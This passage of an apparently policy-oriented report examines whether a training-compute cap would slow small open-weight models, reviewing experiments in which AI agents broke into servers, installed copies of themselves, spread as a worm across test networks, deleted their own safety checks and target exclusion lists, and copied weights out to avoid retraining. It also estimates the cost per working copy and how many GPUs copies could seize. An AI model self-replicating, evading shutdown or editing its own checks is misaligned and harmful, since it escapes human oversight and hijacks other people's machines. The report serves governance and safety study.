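A second calculation estimates when single-GPU models would match the best current model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 174 on Epoch AI's index. Single-GPU models gained about 12 points a year between gpt-oss-20B in August 2025 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in April 2026. If they have kept up that pace, the best one scores about 153 in December 2026, 21 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Without a cap, single-GPU models would reach 174 in September 2028 at the same pace.

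Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* comes closest to measuring progress under a cap. It compares 19 open reasoning models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It judges the quality of their pre-training by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Among models with equally good pre-training, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall, so about half of the progress came from post-training and from letting models reason for longer.

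Perplexity would still improve under a compute cap, because developers would keep finding better pre-training methods. The table therefore includes a case in which half of the remaining gain still occurs. In every case with a cap, the cap starts in December 2026.

| Assumption | Points gained per year on a 32 GB card | Reaches 174 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, progress continues at the recent pace | 12 | September 2028 |
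| Cap, post-training improves as before and half of the other gains survive | 9.5 | Early 2029 |
| Cap, only post-training improves | 6.9 | December 2029 |
| Cap, post-training improves half as fast | 3.5 | Around the end of 2032 |
| Cap, and all research stops | 0 | Never |

In the third case, Ivanov's 95% interval gives dates from April 2029 to April 2031. The pace of 12 points a year is based on only two models, so the first date could easily be wrong by several months too. Epoch AI's 2025 lag of 6 to 12 months would give a date in 2027, but that would require single-card models to improve about twice as fast as they have recently.

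The cap delays the ability in every case, by a few months or several years. None of these cases supports the idea that a cap would make single-GPU models more capable than they would have been without one at the same date, but it could bring them closer to the best models that defenders have. Without a cap, the frontier would reach about 200 points by September 2028 if it kept gaining 14 points a year. Under a cap, it would advance only through better post-training and better use of old models.

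The draft treaty's post-training limit would narrow the gap further, because it counts operations and smaller models use fewer of them per token. With 10^23 FLOP, a developer could train Kimi K3 on another 160 billion tokens, or a model with 3 billion active parameters on another 5.6 trillion. Defenders would have more time to prepare for a given ability, but a smaller advantage when it arrived. They could make up for some of that lost advantage by running more copies of their models, since the cap doesn't limit inference.

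### Would a cap speed up research into efficiency?

The table's figures assume that research continues at its past pace or slower, but a cap might also speed it up. A company that can't get ahead with a larger training run has to compete through better algorithms, data and post-training. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues found that Chinese researchers did relatively more work on compression and efficient inference after the American chip controls. Ivanov also doubts that the measured rate would hold if post-training and longer reasoning were the only ways left to improve models.

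Companies would have plenty of chips for such work. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. The draft treaty lets developers train with up to 10^22 FLOP without reporting it, which is enough for a compute-optimal model of 9 billion parameters. A company with 100,000 H100s, running at half their rated speed, could do more than 400 such runs a day. Unless an agreement also restricted research, companies under a cap could use the chips that now train giant models to experiment on small ones.

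The opposing case is that progress in efficiency depends on large models. Methods that work in small experiments can fail in larger ones, so developers test them at increasing scale before relying on them. Smaller developers have also relied heavily on the leaders, copying their reasoning methods and training on their models' output. Ivanov's 6.9 points a year may include much of this borrowed progress, which would run out if the leaders stopped training stronger models.

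The argument about scale is weaker for models that fit on a gaming card than for frontier models. A developer under a cap of 10^24 FLOP can test a new method at the full size of any model the cap allows, and a method that helps only above the cap is no use to a 30-billion-parameter model trained below it. Losing new ideas and teacher models from the frontier is the more serious obstacle, and how much that would slow small models is unknown.

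The pace of research also determines how long a cap stays effective. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, lowering the cap tenfold delays that ability by about two years. At the slowest rate that Pilz and colleagues cite, the delay would be almost seven years.

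## Have small models copied themselves in experiments?

Open-weight models that fit on one data-centre GPU have copied themselves in experiments, though only onto machines that researchers had made easy to take over. To copy itself, an agent has to gain access to another machine, move the weights there, install the software that runs them, start the model, and start an agent harness that uses it. Benchmark scores give a rough idea of how capable a small model is, but they don't show whether it could complete these steps.

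### Separate skills and the whole task

Early tests measured the steps separately. RepliBench, a benchmark from 2025, has separate tasks for obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, installing them on new computers and staying there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it could try each task ten times. With ten tries, even a model that succeeds on only one in 15 attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

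The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the success rate on its simplified replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The models tested were the best of their time, and most were far too large to run on a gaming graphics card.

An agent can score well on each step of a task but poorly on the whole task. If it gets each of five steps right 60% of the time, it completes all five in 8% of attempts, unless it notices its mistakes and tries again. Measuring how often it recovers requires testing the full sequence.

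### Installing a copy on a machine the model can already use

In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, which tested every step of self-replication except breaking into a computer. They built 32 AI systems by combining different open-weight models with the same simple harness. They told each system to replicate itself in a new container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer, and gave it the login details for a service that provides containers. The container had one Nvidia A800 GPU, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market, with 80 GB of memory.

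The agent had to work out the steps by itself. The researchers had deliberately left some necessary packages off the installation list, so the agent also had to find out which ones were missing. A trial counted as a success if both the copied model and its harness were running and responding to requests.

Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once in ten trials. In further tests, a system based on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 also handled missing software, occupied network ports and a nearly full disk, sometimes by stopping other programs or deleting files.

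Pan and colleagues say the success rate rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. But Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in 30% of its trials, and Qwen2.5-32B in 70%, the same as the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large. With only ten trials per system, a difference of two or three successes could easily be chance. Models with more than 30 billion parameters also had two hours per trial, while the others had only 40 minutes. The extra time was mainly for transferring larger files, but any left over gave the large models more chances to fix mistakes.

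The result for Mistral Large also shows that a compressed model can copy itself. The model would need 246 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so it must have run at about 4 bits to fit on the container's single GPU.

Two studies from 2026 measured whether a model could install itself on another machine, as one step within larger experiments. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-spreading agent built at the University of Toronto. A separate test in that study measured whether the agent could install its model on GPU machines when it already had administrator access. In Air and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.6-27B had to break into the target first, and the table counts only the runs in which it gained full control.

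| Study | Model | Working copies, once the agent had access |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Guan and colleagues | An unnamed open-weight model from 2025 | 22 of 32 (69%) |
| Air and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 28 (57%) |

A model that fits on one data-centre GPU can install itself on a suitable machine in more than half of its attempts. The experiments' set-ups differ too much to rank the models. Pan and colleagues put ready-made scripts for starting the model in the agent's files, Guan and colleagues wrote special tools for copying, and Air and colleagues used ordinary coding harnesses.

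The main difficulty is getting the model to run on the new machine. In the Toronto test, the agent started a copy of its harness in 30 of 32 attempts but also got the model working there in only 22. Qwen3.6-27B moved its weights to the target in 27 runs but failed to start them in 11 of those.

### Breaking in first

In May 2026 Air and colleagues published the first experiments in which a model both broke into a machine and installed itself there. Each target was a server running a web application with one planted weakness. The prompt gave the server's address and told the agent to break in, find login details and install a full copy of the model and its harness. For the open-weight models, the agent that broke in launched another agent to do the copying, so that the work didn't exceed one context window.

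The researchers also tested closed models, including Claude Opus 4.6. A closed model can't access its own weights, so these agents installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Their results show how well a stronger model can install a copy of another model, but none of them copied itself.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Gained full control | Working copy | Working copy, counting refusals as failures |
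|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 of 26 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 of 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 of 124 | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 58% | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (installing Qwen's weights) | 36 of 40 | 97% | 81% | 72% |

All columns except the last leave out runs in which the model refused the task. This makes a large difference for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which refused 62% of the time. GPT-5.4's success rate drops from 33% to 15% when refusals count as failures.

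The higher rates are the better guide to what a criminal could achieve, because a criminal can reword the request or fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its refusals. An unmodified model spreading without such help would sometimes refuse, and its refusals are hard to predict. The same Qwen model never refused in 114 runs against another target, but refused 78% of the time in tests at the next stage.

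The older closed models broke into their targets more easily than they copied themselves. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, produced one in 16% of its runs, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, did so in 81%. Nearly all of this improvement came from better handling of large files and software installation.

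The targets were much easier to break into than real servers. Each had a well-known type of weakness and no defensive software, and the web application contained login details for the whole machine, which is rare in practice. Breaking into better-protected servers could become the main obstacle again.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four GPU servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine. It broke into the American server, installed itself there and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to the Finnish server, and the Finnish copy to the Indian one. Each target had a different weakness, and nobody intervened. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

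The chain proves that repeated copying is possible, but not that it is reliable. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, copies produced a further working copy in 9% of runs against the second target and 6% against the third, again leaving out refusals. A low success rate would not necessarily stop the spread, because a copy can try again on other machines:

new copies per copy = attempts × success rate

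The number of copies grows if each copy replicates successfully more than once on average. That takes four attempts per copy at a success rate of 33%, and 17 at 6%. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts would take less than a day if failures took no longer than successes.

But a copy would also need to find that many reachable servers with similar weaknesses and large enough GPUs before anyone shut it down. The experiment skipped this search because the researchers had set up each machine to reach the next target under the same name. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

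### One GPU host serving many infected machines

Few computers have an 80 GB GPU, so a worm that needed one on every machine would soon run out of targets. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to spread to machines without one too. When it takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs the model there. On any other machine, it installs only the harness, which sends its queries to an infected GPU host. If that host is overloaded or becomes unavailable, the queries go to another infected GPU host.

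The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and smart devices. They repeated the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4 of them. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of queries to the model.

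The agent usually identified the right weakness but gained control in only 44% of attempts. Two thirds of the failures came from errors in the attack code it wrote. The worm still spread because different copies kept retrying the difficult machines.

The model could also use knowledge that wasn't in its weights. Three machines had weaknesses that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. With public documents about these weaknesses, the agent gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

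The worm's spread to 20.4 machines did not involve installing the model. To run the 15 experiments at the same time, the researchers used a shared pool of 30 GPUs, about two per network, to handle all queries. Five machines in each network counted as GPU hosts but had no real GPU in these runs. The main experiment therefore measures how the harness spreads when the model is always available. The 69% in the earlier table is how often the agent could install the model when it already had access. Guan and colleagues warn that a worm starting with a single GPU host might spread more slowly.

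The network was also easier for the worm to spread through than a real one. Every machine had at least one weakness and could reach every other machine, and none had software for detecting attacks. But the researchers left out features that would help the worm hide.

Sharing GPU hosts weakens the link between a model's size and the number of machines it could infect. In the experiment, each A100 could handle about three queries at once and each RTX PRO 6000 about six, so one host could support several harness-only copies, which have no weights of their own. A large model on a powerful server could support such copies too, though more machines can host a small model. Harness-only copies stop working when they can't reach any host, so defenders could stop them all by disabling the hosts.

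The researchers once accidentally included the test network's administrator passwords with the worm's code. The worm found them, shared them among its copies and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which then spread through the network again. The passwords made spreading much easier than it would normally be.

The agent also changed its own code several times to get around obstacles. It removed addresses from a list of machines it was not supposed to attack and deleted a check that kept copies from starting outside the test environment. It did not get past the barriers outside the virtual machines.

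### Training a successor instead of copying the file

A model could also reproduce by writing a program that trains a new model. In the artificial-life study *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asked models to write a program that trains a small network on the program's own text. The network then had to reproduce the program well enough to train another network. A model passed if its program led to a working "grandchild".

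Five of nine leading models passed. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B also passed, out of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters that Hintze used through an online service. None of 18 models that Hintze ran locally at 4 bits per parameter passed.

This doesn't show that quantization was the cause. Many of the local models were smaller or older, and the two successful open-weight models were not among them. Each local model with more than 8 billion parameters was tested in only one conversation, with up to five rounds to correct its program. Chance may also explain why Qwen3.8-27B failed although the older Qwen3.6-27B passed, since each was also tested in only one conversation.

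These successors are not copies of the models that wrote the programs. The network in Hintze's example has 1.2 million parameters and learns nothing except its program. Hintze also tried to pass on real knowledge by training a new network on the output of Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. After training on 2 billion tokens, which took about three days on an RTX 5090, the new network had recovered only about a third of Qwen3-0.6B's advantage over guessing on a set of benchmarks.

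Copying the 1.2 GB file of such a model takes seconds and loses nothing, so a model that can access its own weights does not need to train a successor. A training-compute cap would hardly restrict such training anyway, since the three-day run used roughly 10^19 operations, a thousandth of what the draft treaty allows without a report.

### Size, generation and harness

Larger models in the same family generally completed more of the steps in the Fudan experiments. But newer models also did better than older ones of the same size. Llama 3.3 70B scored 32% higher on completed steps than Llama 3.1 70B, which had come out less than five months earlier. Pan and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation (0.69) between a system's success rate and its model's score on a general benchmark, so small models should get better at copying themselves as they catch up with older large ones in general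 ability.

Of the two 35-billion-parameter Qwen models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained full control of the target in 36% of runs and its successor in 81%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The newer model also made working copies of itself in four of 31 runs, while the older one made none in 25. This difference is less certain, because if the two models were equally good at copying themselves, the newer one would still get all four successes about 9% of the time.

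Air and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often than a model more than four times its size. But each model had fewer than 50 runs, and the likely ranges for their true success rates overlap, at 22% to 47% for the small model and 10% to 33% for the large one. The small model also came from a newer generation and used a different harness, Alibaba's Qwen Code instead of OpenAI's Codex.

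The large model often failed at the handover between agents. It launched the copying agent in only 15 of the 30 runs in which it had taken control, while Qwen3.6-27B did so in 27 of 28. The harness can't fully explain this gap, because Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also used Qwen Code and launched the copying agent in only 10 of 25 runs.

Qwen3.6-27B is larger than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in active parameters, which are what a training-compute cap counts. If Alibaba trained these models on 36 trillion tokens, as it did with Qwen3, they took the following amounts of compute.

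| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Below a cap of 10^24? | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2.2 × 10^24 | No | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 6.5 × 10^23 | Yes | 13% |

On these assumptions, a cap would have ruled out the two models that copied themselves most often. A developer could still train a 27-billion-parameter model on less text, and that model might copy itself less reliably. But the weights of all three models are already public.

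A training-compute cap wouldn't affect harnesses, which Guan and colleagues argue matter more than the model's own ability. Earlier studies had judged single-GPU models too weak for such attacks because the models lose track of earlier findings, repeat failed attempts and write faulty commands. The Toronto harness splits the work into stages, keeps notes, makes the agent abandon plans that aren't working and supplies instructions when they become relevant. Its special tools handle most of the copying, which succeeded on 88% of the machines the agent had taken over.

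Because the main experiments used only one model, they don't show how much of this success came from the harness. Still, Air and colleagues used unmodified coding harnesses and didn't optimize their prompts for any particular model, so a purpose-built harness would probably raise the success rates.

### From data-centre GPUs to gaming cards and TV boxes

The single-GPU experiments in which models installed themselves used cards with at least 80 GB of memory, two and a half times as much as the best gaming card, the RTX 5090. Air and colleagues point out that their smaller models fit on an RTX 5090, and conclude that replication is possible on consumer hardware. Pan and colleagues note that a 14-billion-parameter model can run on a personal computer. Neither group tested replication on a gaming card.

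Less memory would probably make replication harder. Air and colleagues report that copying agents usually failed because their context overflowed or a file transfer took too long. A gaming card would make the context problem worse, because even a 4-bit model leaves little memory for the cache. The transfer would be easier, though, because the file would be smaller.

Anthropic researchers tested models on much cheaper hardware, internet-connected household devices, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). A 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). Together the boxes generated 0.39 tokens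 per second. At that speed, an agent that has to write 100,000 tokens to make a copy would need about three days, and Zhou and Freeman expect that the number of copies might double every few days.

In a separate test, an agent had to set itself up on one simulated Android device and spread to others. Saxton reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials. The devices had an open maintenance connection that required no password, so the researchers call this result an upper bound. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

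These results don't yet show a model spreading across cheap devices. GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on the devices it reached. The 26-billion-parameter model did run on the TV boxes, but models of that size can't yet complete the whole task. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics object that the experiments were simplified, ran the controlling model elsewhere and don't show self-replication. The objection is correct, and the researchers themselves wrote that they "don't yet have a full rogue replicator". But it doesn't settle how soon small models will be able to complete the whole task.

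Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Osman forecasts that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on a single RTX 5090 a year later than that. The forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because a small model could learn the skills needed for replication before it matches GLM-5.2 in general.

Devices much cheaper than a gaming graphics card can hold only very weak models. Saxton ran a 1-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 3 series on a small household computer with 4 GB of memory and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control. The model followed its three rules but also tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. This was an informal test done in one evening, but a model that can't keep to a list of three devices is unlikely to manage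 the long sequence of steps that replication takes.

### Copying without being told to

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers told the agent in its prompt to copy itself or spread. Evidence about uninstructed copying comes from a few artificial situations. Pan and colleagues gave a system based on Qwen2.5-72B a document saying that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, and asked it to keep the system running during the upgrade. It copied itself to another machine, but the request to keep running came close to suggesting that it do so.

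Air and colleagues cite two other studies. In one, more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and were under pressure to keep a service working. In the other, researchers fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When the model had an opportunity to copy its weights out, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

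The UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of spontaneous replication attempts by the end of 2025. This offers some reassurance about models acting on their own, but much less about people deliberately releasing self-spreading agents.

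## What do copies cost to run, and how many machines could host them?

Every autonomous copy runs on a machine that somebody pays for, whether the copy rented it or broke into it. Rent determines how much money a copy must earn or steal to keep running, and the number of suitable machines limits how far copies could spread.

### Monthly rent

In May 2026 Air and colleagues put the price of renting cloud GPUs at $1 to $2 an hour for one A100 and $5 to $8 for two H100s. Over a month of 730 hours, that is $730 to $1,460 for the A100 and $3,650 to $5,840 for the pair of H100s. By November, typical prices were at the top of those ranges. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) tracks the prices that 75 providers post, and the table is based on its medians for November.

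| Hardware | A model that fits | Price per hour | Price per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 (24 GB) | 27 billion parameters, 4-bit | $0.48 | $350 |
| One RTX 5090 (32 GB) | The same, with a longer context | $0.72 | $530 |
| One A100 (80 GB) | 27 billion parameters, 16-bit | $1.94 | $1,400 |
| Two H100s | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 8-bit | $7.84 | $5,700 |
| Eight H100s | Kimi K2 (1 trillion parameters), 4-bit | $31.36 | $22,900 |
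| Eight B300s | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) | $74.56 | $54,400 |

A copy of the largest open model therefore costs over 100 times as much to rent as a copy that fits on a gaming card. The A100 figure may be a little low here, because the median also includes a cheaper 40 GB version.

Prices vary widely between providers. Laurent (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Prices*, found that a server with eight H100s cost $55.04 an hour at Amazon in September and $88.49 at Google. IntuitionLabs (2026), which published Laurent's report, lists a similar server at $98.32 on Microsoft's Azure and a single H100 for as little as $1.33 on the marketplace Vast.ai. Azure's price per chip is about nine times Vast.ai's. Customers often pay less than the posted price. In mid-October, H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental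 Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

A copy that can tolerate interruptions could run for even less, because providers discount spare capacity that they can take back at any time. Sarı puts the typical discount at 46% for the group of chips that includes the RTX 4090, which would bring the cheapest set-up in the table to about $190 a month. Buying the hardware saves money only in the long run, since an RTX 5090 at November's lowest price of $6,599 costs as much as renting one for a year. Somebody also has to install it.

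Being able to afford a machine doesn't guarantee that one is available, though. In early November, Sarı found that providers marked 57% of their RTX 4090 listings as available, compared with 30% for the H100 and 10% for the B300. These shares count catalogue entries rather than chips, so they show only roughly how scarce each GPU is. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100s without a long contract as sold out from February through April 2026. Small models have another advantage in a shortage because the cards they need are easier to find.

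### One machine, several agents

These prices are for one set of weights, which can serve several agents at once. Each agent has its own session, a separate conversation with its own cache. The number of sessions depends mostly on the memory left after loading the weights.

A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits leaves about 64 GB free on an A100. If each agent keeps 50,000 tokens in its context, and the cache is the typical size for a model with ordinary attention, a session takes 13 GB. Four sessions fit, and each costs 49 cents an hour. The worm experiment by Guan and colleagues had a similar number of sessions, three per A100. With a design that needs a quarter of the cache, 19 sessions would fit, at 10 cents an hour each.

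Large models gain even more from sharing. Kimi K3 leaves over 400 GB free on a server with eight B300s, and its compact cache takes less than 2 GB for 50,000 tokens. The server has room for at least 200 sessions, which lowers the price to 37 cents an hour each. Every session could write up to about 35 tokens per second by the bandwidth formula, slightly more than on the A100.

A full Kimi K3 server can cost about as much per agent as a small model. The small model's main advantage is its low minimum price. A single copy with little money can start on a gaming card for $350 a month, while the first Kimi K3 agent costs $54,400 and the next 199 add almost nothing to the bill. This advantage matters less to a criminal group that can afford a large server and has enough work to fill it.

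### Cost per finished task

A weaker model can often match a stronger one by working longer. It can reason more, try several approaches or check its answers, all of which use more inference compute. The hourly price of running a copy can therefore be a poor guide to what it costs to complete a task.

In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared five techniques for reducing one kind of compute by using more of the other. In one, a model writes many candidate answers and a filter selects the good ones. This gave the same performance with a tenth of the training compute but about 30 times as much inference. As a rule of thumb, they expect each technique to cut one kind of compute by a factor of ten and increase the other by somewhat more than that. Combining techniques might save a factor of 100 to 1,000.

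In a project for the institute that drafted the treaty, Ruiloba Portilla repeated the comparison using newer models (*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, 2026). To score 70% on the science test GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens. Models trained with 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25 rather than 14.

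Tokens from a smaller model are cheaper, which makes up for part of the difference:

cost per task = tokens per task × price per hour ÷ tokens per hour

For example, a dense model trained on 200 tokens per parameter has 29 billion parameters if it is trained with 10^24 FLOP, and 91 billion if it is trained with 10^25. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller model fits on an RTX 5090 and the larger one on an H100. This example assumes that the larger model needs 100,000 tokens for a task and the smaller one needs 14 times as many. The speeds are the limits set by memory bandwidth, with one session per card.

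| | 29 billion parameters, RTX 5090 | 91 billion parameters, H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.72 | $3.92 |
| Tokens per second | 124 | 74 |
| Tokens per task | 1.4 million | 100,000 |
| Time per task | 3 hours 9 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Cost per task | $2.27 | $1.48 |

The small copy costs less than a fifth as much per hour as the large one, but each finished task costs 50% more and takes eight times as long. If the small model needed 25 times as many tokens as the large one, instead of 14, the task would cost about $4. The small model is cheaper only if it needs less than nine times as many tokens. On an easy task that both models can do with 100,000 tokens, the small one would cost 16 cents.

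Whether replication is cheap or expensive for a small model depends on how hard the task is for it. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models that OpenAI released together, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that large models make better use of extra tokens on hard tasks and perhaps on long ones. Breaking into a well-defended server and installing a model there is both hard and long. The comparison used only two settings for each model, so it indicates the direction of the effect but doesn't reliably measure its size.

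The experiments on replication allow a more direct estimate, because failed attempts cost money too:

cost per working copy = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Successful runs in the study by Air and colleagues took 30 to 60 minutes. The following estimates assume that every attempt takes an hour at November's prices. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of runs on one A100, so each working copy costs about $6. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs on two H100s, so each copy costs $41. A copy of the sparse Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which also ran on one A100, costs $15. These estimates cover only the attacking machine and exclude the search for targets.

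In this case the 27-billion-parameter model was cheaper per hour and per finished copy. That fits the trade-off, because it needed the fewest attempts of the three and probably took the most compute to train. A new small model trained under a cap would probably need more attempts, so each of its copies would cost more.

### Where extra inference stops helping

In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and the run that used the most tokens usually didn't get the highest score. Models trained with more compute did better at any given number of tokens. The point where scores level off has generally risen over time, so the limits for today's models may not hold for later ones. Epoch AI also finds that training and inference compute can be traded for each other only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

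Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and can recognize when it has. If each attempt takes an hour, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would need about $2,000 of A100 time per working copy. The older Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made no copy in 25 runs, so its success rate could be a few percent, or it could be zero, in which case no budget would be large enough.

Villalobos and Atkinson make an exception for tasks where answers are easy to check and failure does no harm. For these tasks, a million times more inference could replace a thousand times more training, because the model can keep generating answers until one works. They mention hacking as a possible example. An agent can tell at once whether it has gained access to a machine, but a failed attempt can do harm. Guan and colleagues describe cases in which their worm used the right attack on a service that had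 already stopped responding, probably because of an earlier agent's attempt.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has examined what this trade-off means for regulation. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

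Using 10,000 times as much inference is equivalent to adding 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform almost like one trained with 10^27. If that worked in general, a cap on training compute would not limit ability for anyone with enough chips. Ord doubts that it does yet, because a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference. But developers are raising such limits quickly. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

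Inference also takes up hardware, which matters more for autonomous copies. Ord points out that if each copy uses 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Stealing or downloading the weights removes the need to train the model, but not the need for hardware to run it. By Ord's rule, raising a model's effective training compute tenfold takes about 27 times as much inference. A population of copies with a thousand A100s could therefore run 4,000 ordinary sessions of a small model, or about 150 sessions at the higher level of capability.

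That holds only if the agents need extra inference for everything they do. A later version of the essay, Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), warns that someone who wants high performance on just a few tasks can increase inference on those tasks by a very large amount. A population of copies could do this by using most of its hardware for a week to find one new software flaw, then sharing the flaw with every copy. The Toronto worm already shared passwords in this way.

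A cap would probably make this trade-off more important. Developers who can't train larger models have more reason to build models that perform well by reasoning for longer. Copies of such models would need more chip time for the same work, which weakens the argument that small copies would be cheap and numerous.

### How many machines could host a copy?

Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in the four years to January 2026, most of them with at least 80 GB of memory. Nvidia doesn't publish the number, so they worked it out from about $472 billion in data-centre revenue and reported prices of roughly $25,000 to $40,000 per chip. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives 12 to 19 million. The true number could be lower because the revenue includes networking equipment, but the estimate also leaves out everything shipped since January 2026.

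These chips are in many places. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100s. Only 335 to 1,325 draw more than 10 megawatts. Many of these data centres contain few or no AI chips, but a copy of a small model needs only one suitable GPU.

Gaming cards are harder to count because Nvidia doesn't publish shipments by memory size. People buy tens of millions of desktop graphics cards a year, most with 16 GB of memory or less. Even on a 16 GB card, a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits leaves almost no room for context. If people bought 150 million cards in five years and one in thirty had at least 24 GB, about five million could host a useful copy. The sales figure and the one-in-thirty share are both guesses, and the result could easily be wrong by a factor of three. These cards are also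 unreliable hosts, because their owners turn their computers off at night and notice when games run slowly.

The number of machines that a copy could take over is far smaller. Most data-centre GPUs belong to large companies with their own security staff, and many can't be reached from the internet. Air and colleagues write that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, though they expect that fraction to grow. Without a count of GPU servers that are both reachable and poorly secured, we can only work out what different shares would mean. The table does this, assuming a total of 15 million data-centre GPUs.

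| Share of GPUs that copies could take over | Most copies of a one-GPU model | Most copies of an eight-GPU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 150,000 | 19,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 | 1,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,500 | 190 |

The share affects the number of possible hosts much more than the model's size does. A model that needs eight GPUs has at most an eighth as many possible hosts as a model that needs one, and fewer if it needs a recent type of chip. But moving from one row to the next changes the number tenfold, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

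Criminals already run programs on other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency, so some computing power can clearly be stolen. Guan and colleagues modelled parts of their test network on such cases. One machine had an unprotected control interface of the kind that the criminal group TeamTNT used for mining. Another, with a GPU, had a programming notebook that required no password. In spring 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in Marimo, another notebook program, within ten hours of its disclosure. Programming notebooks are common on machines used for AI work, but these cases don't show how many of the affected machines had a large GPU.

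### Could copies pay their way?

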